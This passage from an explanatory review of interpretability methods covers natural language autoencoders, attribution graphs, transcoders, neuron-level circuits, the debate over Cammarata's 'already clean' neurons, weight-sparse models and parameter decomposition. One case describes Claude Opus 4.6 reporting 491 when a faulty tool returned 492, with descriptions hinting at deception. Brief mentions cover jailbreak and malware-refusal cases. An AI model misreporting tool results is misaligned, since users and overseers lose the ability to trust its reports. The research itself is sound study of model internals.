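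The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit before the model had started that line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, although the steering worked only about half the time. In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't reappear on Anthropic's public interface.

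Both tests are better evidence for the reconstructor than for the verbalizer. Adding a "mouse" direction might change the rhyme even if the original activation contained no plan to write "rabbit".

### How a description can add content

NLA descriptions contain false claims at a substantial rate, and the rate stays roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description included a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. The verbalizer is probably filling in plausible details, which it can do because it is a full language model. If an activation encodes only "Korean court history", the verbalizer can add a chronicle from that period.

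The reward doesn't reliably remove such guesses and may encourage some of them. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction most on average, but deleting a false claim on a related subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Naming the wrong chronicle may still help the reconstructor find the right region of activation space.

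Training can also add content to the descriptions. The prompt for the initial summaries asked Claude what a model must be "thinking about", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer's own weights can add content too. In an audit of a model trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study, the NLA sometimes named the study, even though the NLA's own training text never mentioned it. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so the name could have come from the activation or from the copied weights. Running the same verbalizer on activations from a model not trained on information about the study would help distinguish these sources.

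Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about an activation. A direct question can make them more likely to make things up, because its wording suggests an answer. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction.

Claims about broad themes are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. These patterns were found in claims about the input text, which anyone can check, unlike claims about what the model was thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* therefore calls a description "implausible" rather than false if it mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, since the model could conceivably have represented dogs.

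For claims like these, researchers need a second method. In one case, Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the result of a calculation although a deliberately faulty tool had returned 492. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced how latents influenced the answer. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem, and it outweighed one for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output. This supports the claim that the model had calculated the answer in advance. The descriptions also mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but the trace doesn't test that claim.

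## Attribution graphs

A list of the latents active on a prompt may show what the model represents, but not how one representation leads to the next. To find that out, researchers build circuits with latents as nodes.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* built a graph of SAE latents to explain how Pythia-70m handles subject-verb agreement. It trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, and treated each latent at each position as a node. It then used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each node and edge, and kept those with the largest effects.

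In circuits of SAE latents, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison overstates the latents' advantage, because their circuits also included the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes, and performance fell sharply when the residual-stream errors were removed. The circuit that the researchers interpreted by hand, for phrases like "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes but a faithfulness of only 0.21. One of its pathways links the subject's number to matching verbs, and another carries the number to the end of the relative clause, using latents that detect clause boundaries.

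The edges in a circuit of SAE latents are harder to interpret than the nodes. Two latents usually have at least one MLP block between them, with thousands of nonlinear neurons. An estimate of one latent's effect on the other that uses gradients through those neurons may not hold for a large change in the first latent or for another input.

### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get around this problem by replacing the MLP block. A transcoder reads the MLP block's input *x* and learns to produce the block's output from a few active latents:

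*loss = ‖transcoder(x) − MLP(x)‖² + λ × (sum of latent activations)*

Each latent therefore stands in for part of the block's computation. Its direct contribution, through the residual stream, to a latent in a later transcoder is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

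In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that extended this approach. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

*reconstructed MLP output at layer n = sum over layers k ≤ n of [decoder from k to n × latent activations at k]*

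This design shortens the circuits, because models often repeat the same information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row. The cross-layer version collapsed them into latents in the first layer. But it left out an interaction that the per-layer graph showed, in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthened each other from layer to layer. If this interaction also occurs in the original model, the shorter graph misdescribes the model.

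Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU.

### A replacement that matches on one prompt

A replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of all its MLP blocks. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement, with 10 million latents, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Still, reconstruction errors build up because each layer receives slightly wrong input from the ones before it.

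To study a particular prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original model, record the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back to the reconstruction as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the layer normalisation denominators at their values from the original run.

The local replacement's outputs now match the original's exactly, but this is not evidence that it works in the same way, because the correction would make them match however bad the transcoder was.

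Freezing the attention weights and normalization denominators also makes the direct influence between latents linear. With its attention weights fixed, a head only adds up vectors from other positions in fixed proportions and multiplies them by fixed matrices. Normalization divides by a fixed number, which is also linear, and the transcoder has replaced the MLP blocks. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold inside each latent, so a latent's input before the threshold is exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier nodes.

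### One edge in numbers

Each contribution is an edge of the attribution graph:

*edge = activation of the source × (decoder of the source → frozen path → encoder of the target)*

The part in brackets is a single number, the linear weight between the two latents. Suppose a latent on the token "Dallas" has an activation of 4 and the decoder vector (1, 0), in a model with only two dimensions. A head turns this vector into (0, 1) and carries it to the last token with an attention weight of 0.5. Normalisation divides the result by 2, and the target latent has the encoder vector (0.2, 0.8). Then

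*weight = 0.5 × (0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.2*

*edge = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8*

In a real graph, this weight is a sum over all paths through heads and the residual stream, and over all the layers the source writes to.

If the target's other incoming edges add up to 1.7, its total input is 2.5. With a threshold of 1, its activation is 2.5, and removing the Dallas latent would lower that to 1.7. With a threshold of 2, removing the latent would lower the activation to 0, because 1.7 is below the threshold. The edge measures how much the source contributes to the target's input, which isn't always how much the target's activation would change if the source were removed.

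### Pruning and grouping

An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: the prompt's token embeddings, the active latents, the error terms and the output logits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of its scaled edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. With the scaled edges in a matrix *A*, the influences between all pairs of nodes are

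*B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I*

For example, suppose a latent directly provides 10% of the input to the output node. It also provides 50% of the input to a second latent, which provides 40% of the input to the output node. The first latent's influence on the output is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

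Researchers then group latents with similar roles into supernodes by hand. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three latents responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this answer, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped the three into one supernode. They usually test a supernode by changing the activations of all its latents together in the original model.

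### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The second paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million latents. Its cases include refusals, jailbreaks and unfaithful written reasoning. The simplest is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

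The graph contained both routes. In one, latents for Dallas promoted latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" promoted a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital". This group and the Texas latents together promoted "say Austin". The other route consisted of direct positive edges from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by setting groups of latents to negative multiples of their original activations. When they inhibited the Dallas group, the Texas latents became less active, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

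To swap Texas for California, the researchers first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the latents for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas latents and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence that the model can use the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce Sacramento. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came from that step and how much from the memorised link. Some swaps to places that aren't US states needed stronger interventions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the example with neurons as nodes.

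### Planning a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took their carrot couplet from this work, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to latents for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break, before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme at the last word.

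Suppressing the "rabbit" latents at the line break made the model write a line that ended naturally in "habit". The same latents promoted the word "like" before the final word, through latents for comparisons, so the planned ending affected earlier words in the line. When the researchers tried an intervention at each token, only the one at the line break changed the final word.

They then injected latents for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. One of their example lines for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the 70% may include lines that end in a related word.

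The injections show that a word represented at the line break can control the ending, but not how often the model plans without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether the transcoder had missed such latents in the other poems or the model had improvised. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a further study of rhymes by Hanna and Ameisen, which uses two conditions for planning. The model must represent the word before writing it, and that representation must affect whether the model writes the word.

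### How well the graphs predict interventions

Some of the interventions were almost certain to succeed. The method computes altered MLP outputs for a range of layers, holds them fixed, and lets only the later layers respond. Within that range, a latent's direct effect on another follows from the same weights that produced the edge, so the graph is almost certainly right about it. The interventions mainly test whether the effect continues to later latents and to the output, as it did with "Sacramento". Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect.

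In a broader test, researchers ablated every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the change in later latents. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence scores. The researchers also compared the effects of the same interventions in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for short chains of latents than for long ones.

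Lindsey and colleagues report that, by their own judgement, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from among these successes.

### What the graphs leave out

An error node influences other nodes but has no incoming edges, so nobody can trace a path back beyond it. In one example, a request for malware was written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

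Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of influence from the prompt to the output that passes through no error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. On one prompt that ends in "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness. The replacement score is lower because a single error node excludes a whole path. If 80% of every node's input were free of errors, only about half of the influence would still be error-free after three steps (0.8³ = 0.51).

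Per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 for replacement and 0.78 for completeness on the same prompt, so the cross-layer transcoder's advantage was mostly in unbroken paths. *Cross-Layer TopK* proposes a cross-layer transcoder that divides a fixed number of active latents among the layers as needed. It scored best of four designs on 100 prompts, but it beat the design with a fixed number per layer by only 0.04 for replacement and 0.008 for completeness.

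**Attention** is a separate gap that better reconstruction of the MLP blocks wouldn't close. The method takes the attention patterns from the original run, so a graph can show what a head copied but not why it attended to that position. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt" before, but the graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter's position in the list but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

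The graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar people suppress latents for being unable to answer, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan would omit the suppressed latents. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing this question with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

### Beyond a single prompt

Each graph describes one prompt, but parts of the weights between latents are the same for every prompt. These weights could in principle give a general map of the replacement model, but latents that never activate together can have large weights between them by accident, which makes the map hard to read. Weighting each connection by how often its two latents are active together removes much of this interference. It also hides real inhibition, because two latents are never active together if one always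 switches the other off.

The attribution graph was clearest for two-digit addition, where the researchers could check every combination of inputs. On "36+59=", one pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the rough size of the sum while another found its last digit, using a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. The graph had identified the right pathway but did not fully predict its output. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, for 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

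### Adding attention

If a head's query and key both come from vectors made of latents, their dot product splits into one term for each pair of latents. With 100 active latents at each position, there are 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions. The explanation may also be spread over several heads, so looking at each head separately could mislead.

One response is to replace the attention layers too. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) cites Low-Rank Sparse Attention as an example, but warns that learned replacements can be unstable and that the data may not determine a single correct set of latents. Its own method, ACC++, identifies the signals between heads from the original model's activations and its query and key weights. This avoids the risk that a replacement has learned a different mechanism from the original model's.

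*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse, then builds attribution graphs for the retrained model. The graphs still treat the attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why a head attends to a token. They also describe the retrained model rather than the original.

### Automatic grouping

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced the release of an open-source library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models. Grouping the latents was still the slowest step. Ameisen and colleagues had tried clustering them by their decoder vectors or their connections, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

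*ADAG* (2026) measures how similar two latents are in the inputs that activate them and in the outputs they promote. It sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two. If two latents have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.6, the result is 0.72. If the output similarity is −0.6, the result is 0, so the method tends to put latents with opposite effects in different groups. If they were in the same group, the effects of intervening on it would partly cancel out.

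*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the latents in a graph. The model groups the 50 most influential latents, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and then revises the groups. It is instructed to keep latents for a concept separate from latents that promote saying the word, which matters for a claim like the one about Texas and Austin. It is also instructed to produce a cohesive graph of the prompt's main meaning and to leave weakly related latents and most grammatical ones ungrouped. This makes the graphs easier to read, but it could also remove latents that don't fit the expected explanation.

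## Neurons and weights as units of explanation

Researchers who use SAEs or transcoders study the model through a trained substitute. Neurons are already in the model, so a circuit of neurons has no reconstruction error and needs no extra training. Many researchers had given up on neurons because they seemed polysemantic and circuits made of them seemed much too large. In 2025 and 2026, several groups challenged both reasons.

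### Two hundred neurons for agreement

*Sparse Feature Circuits* had put the number of neurons needed for half of Pythia-70m's performance on subject-verb agreement at about 1,500. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues, from the research lab Transluce and Stanford University, point out that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP block's output instead of the neurons in its wider hidden layer. Each neuron has an activation *a* and a fixed output vector *w*, and the block adds them up:

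*MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …*

When only one neuron is active, the hidden layer has a single nonzero value. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP's output spreads that signal over 4,096 coordinates, so a circuit made of output coordinates would need most of them to carry it. The nonlinear function also acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which could make training more likely to align features with those coordinates than with the output coordinates, where nothing comparable applies. Arora and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis to explain their results.

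They repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence templates with 300 sentence pairs each. They estimated every node's effect on the logit difference, kept the highest-scoring nodes, replaced the others with their averages, and measured the result on 40 new pairs. Circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. With integrated gradients, SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. Scoring with RelP, the method that freezes nonlinearities, removed this difference. A circuit of about 200 neurons was then nearly perfectly faithful, and ablating them removed almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

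The neurons also did well when the researchers measured each activation against zero instead of against its value on a matched sentence. This is useful because most real text has no natural matched sentence. The SAEs came from Llama Scope. Their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a node, which if anything helped the SAEs, but a better dictionary might still beat the neurons.

The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism, because only MLP neurons counted as nodes in this circuit and the attention layers kept working as usual. The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed edges between them, they needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness, which is too many for a person to read through as they could a list of 200 neurons.

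### Dallas again

The same researchers repeated Lindsey and colleagues' study of state capitals, but used neurons as the nodes. They gave 50 questions like the one about Dallas to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced a circuit for each. The Dallas circuit had 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 of these that had meaningful automatically generated descriptions. These 23 fell into groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

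On its own, this match is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and knew which groups to look for. Some labels also fit the neurons only loosely. Of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

Interventions gave better evidence. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but the group for the word "state" didn't change it. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. The researchers chose one multiplier for each group, so this test was fairly easy to pass.

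A test on a single neuron was stricter. Arora and colleagues took the most important "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, and scaled it by the same series of multipliers, from 0 to 2, on all 50 questions. On most of them, scaling this neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, as if the model had stopped after the first step. So at least one neuron has a consistent and understandable role across many prompts, but the test doesn't show how many others do.

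### The cat-and-car neuron revisited

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire claimed that this is true of most neurons. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In*, which reported the InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. He now argues that he and his co-authors misread that neuron, and that it detects V shapes.

A shape detector should respond to V-shaped things that are neither cats nor cars, and it should ignore rounded objects. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), the neuron does fire for fox faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The shape description improves on the old one, which predicted none of these responses, though it explains the cat legs less obviously. The old description is still true. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings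 Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars. A later layer that distinguishes cats from cars must still get that information from elsewhere.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. The original idea was that the network stored "car" as a combination of these neurons that later layers could read. He found that nothing reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

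He blames the architecture for the messy neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. When he retrained the network with newer design features but the same size and training data, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If lack of space forced networks to combine unrelated features in single neurons, the smaller versions should have had more of these mixtures.

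### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily conclude that it had two unrelated meanings.

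Under superposition, a neuron would develop differently, because it would combine features that rarely occur together, whether or not they are similar. Following a neuron through training might therefore distinguish the two explanations. Cammarata followed the least legible neurons he could find in the original InceptionV1 design, and they came to respond to additional features that he considered reasonably close to their existing ones.

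But almost any two concepts have some connection, and a person who already knows what a neuron responds to can usually find one. A fairer test would ask someone to predict a neuron's next offshoot before it appears, or to tell real neurons from artificial mixtures of two random ones. Some of Cammarata's examples hold up without much interpretation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a review of the essay, quotes one about a neuron that fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on Bengali text. The addresses, once decoded, and the Bengali, once translated, also contained "pr" words.

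### From 1.7% to 90%

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. He contrasts these figures with the 2023 OpenAI project, in which 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

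A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Many recent models compute each neuron as a product of two readings of the residual stream *x*:

*activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)*

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor, SiLU(*g · x*), acts as a gate, and the second, *u · x*, can make the activation positive or negative. For example, if *g · x* is 3, the gate is about 2.9, and the activation is about 5.7 when *u · x* is 2 and about −5.7 when it is −2. A neuron's positive and negative activations, its two poles, can have different jobs. If 90% of poles have one main job and the poles of a neuron are independent, 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) have one main job at each pole. Some of those neurons have two jobs in total because the jobs at their two poles differ.

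The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose explanations scored above 0.7 in Bills, Cammarata and colleagues' simulation test. A neuron could fail because it was polysemantic, because GPT-4 explained it badly, or because the explanation was right but too vague to predict exact values. The new audit tests only whether the things that activate a pole belong together. As Mowshowitz also notes, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

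Cammarata also examined GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, as Hindustan Times reports. With 500 neurons, the margin of error from sampling is about four percentage points. Because both figures come from the same model, the rise from 1.7% to 70% can't come from newer models having cleaner neurons. It must come from better tools, a looser criterion or both. The remaining rise to 90% may reflect a real difference between the models, but the change from neurons to poles could also contribute.

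### The objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). He thinks the essay uses too loose a definition of a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

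Cammarata partly answers this in the essay. He acknowledges that the percentage depends on how one defines "one thing" and how far one looks into weak activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He thinks the exact number matters little and that it is more important to ask why things share a neuron. That view is reasonable if the goal is to understand how networks learn, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to use the neuron to detect the *Titanic*, because its responses to steam engines are then false alarms.

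Nanda also worries that understanding some of what each neuron does may not give a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might contribute to a dangerous plan only when it fires with a neuron for socks. Cammarata expects understanding to get easier as researchers map more of the network, since each explanation has to fit those around it. His essay calls the most optimistic version of this idea highly speculative.

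Other critics were harsher. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. That could be true even of a model with 90% legible neurons, because labelling every neuron doesn't explain how the neurons produce an answer.

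### The technical paper

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published the technical companion that the essay had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

First, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Then they traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effect was far larger than the others'. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method looks at what a neuron does in the model, so it relies less on a person's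 sense of which texts belong together.

They also had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons and tested whether another model could use them to predict activations. That model distinguished activating passages from random text with 95% accuracy, but this test is easy because even a description that is much too broad can do well. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage they estimated could be undone. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions work on text the agents had not seen.

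Tigges and colleagues are more cautious than the essay. They report that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and that the neuron descriptions work best for strong activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They argue that these activations have most of the effect on later layers, which would make the rest less important to explain.

Their sparsity result covers one model. In a pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts)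 models.

This is consistent with the finding that 200 neurons control subject-verb agreement in Llama. Those neurons control the choice between two verb forms, whereas the 286,000 have to preserve the model's predictions of every possible next token. With that many neurons, a full account of even one forward pass would be very long. inneratom-ai also found that the share of active neurons kept in the model Goodfire tested rises from 7.8% to about 18% if the count includes the expert that processes every token, which Goodfire had left untouched.

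### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron that fires on unrelated texts may still have the same effect on the output each time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 fires when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John". An automatically generated description based on the texts that activate this neuron doesn't include "John".

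In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use this example to argue for labelling neurons by their output. They read the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. An output vector also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

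Neurons look cleaner in these results than in an input-based count, but both can be right. The "John" neuron, for example, is polysemantic in what activates it but has one meaning in what it adds. The J-lens can only show meanings that correspond to tokens, so it reveals little about neurons whose output mainly affects attention or serves as an intermediate step. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. No single neuron contains the fact, although the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts and can be interpreted individually.

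### Training with mostly zero weights

Even a neuron with a clear meaning usually connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues removed most of these connections by forcing most weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand weights remained nonzero. The researchers trained the models to predict Python code, then removed as many nodes as possible while preserving performance on simple tasks.

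One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in three steps:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP block activate. One responds to both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last position attends to the opening mark.
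3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value and copies it to the last position, where a positive value promotes a double mark and a negative value a single one.

The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they removed the circuit's few connections. The circuit also explains why the head attends where it does, which attribution graphs with frozen attention can't do.

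The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of normally trained models with the same loss on ordinary text. But a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a normal model of similar capability. Making the weights sparser made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models had a better trade-off, although the researchers had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also began training sparse models whose activations can be translated to and from those of an existing model, which again raises the question of whether the translation preserves the original mechanism.

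### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition splits a trained model's weights into parts, with the aim that each input needs only a few of them. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), also aims for parts that are individually simple and together add up to the original weights. It uses gradients to estimate which parts matter, and its results depended heavily on the training settings.

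Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaced these estimates in 2025. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

*W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …*

Each component reads the input along one direction, *v*, and writes along another, *u*. A small network predicts an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. SPD then multiplies the component by a random mask:

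*mask = g + (1 − g) × r, with r drawn at random between 0 and 1*

The masks leave a component with an importance of 1 unchanged, but they can shrink one with an importance of 0 by any amount, and the model's output should barely change. Training penalises differences between the sum of the components and the original weights, changes in output under the masks, and high total importance. Random masking is a stricter test than deleting every unimportant component, because two large components that cancel each other out could both be deleted without any effect, whereas shrinking them by different amounts would change the output.

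In the toy network with three features in a plane, the matrix *W* has one column per feature, so it can be split into three components, each of which reads one feature and writes that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, the other two components multiply zero and can have an importance of 0. Splitting *W* into its two rows would give fewer components, but the second and third features would each need both components. SPD's penalty on importance therefore favours the split by features, even though there are more features than dimensions.

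APD and SPD recovered known mechanisms in small networks like this one, where the experimenters could check the answer. Goodfire described SPD in *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* in June 2025. A team led by Lucius Bushnaq turned to language models in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026.

### What each unit gives up

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily, so researchers have to group neurons much as they group latents. Neurons also don't solve the problem of curved concepts, because a neuron, like a latent, can only add a multiple of one fixed vector. A concept such as the number of characters in a line would still be divided among many neurons.

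Using existing neurons can also reduce accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the selected neurons did about as well as trained methods.

Weight-sparse training gives the simplest circuits, but they come from a new, less capable model. Parameter decomposition keeps the original model and can split attention matrices as well as MLP weights. However, it reintroduces a training objective, which assumes that the best explanation uses the fewest parts on each input.

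## How circuits are tested

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives, then ablating the circuit itself and measuring again.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let *m* be the average score on a task, such as the logit difference. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* takes two definitions from earlier circuit studies:

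*faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(everything ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(everything ablated)]*

*completeness = [m(model without the circuit) − m(everything ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(everything ablated)]*

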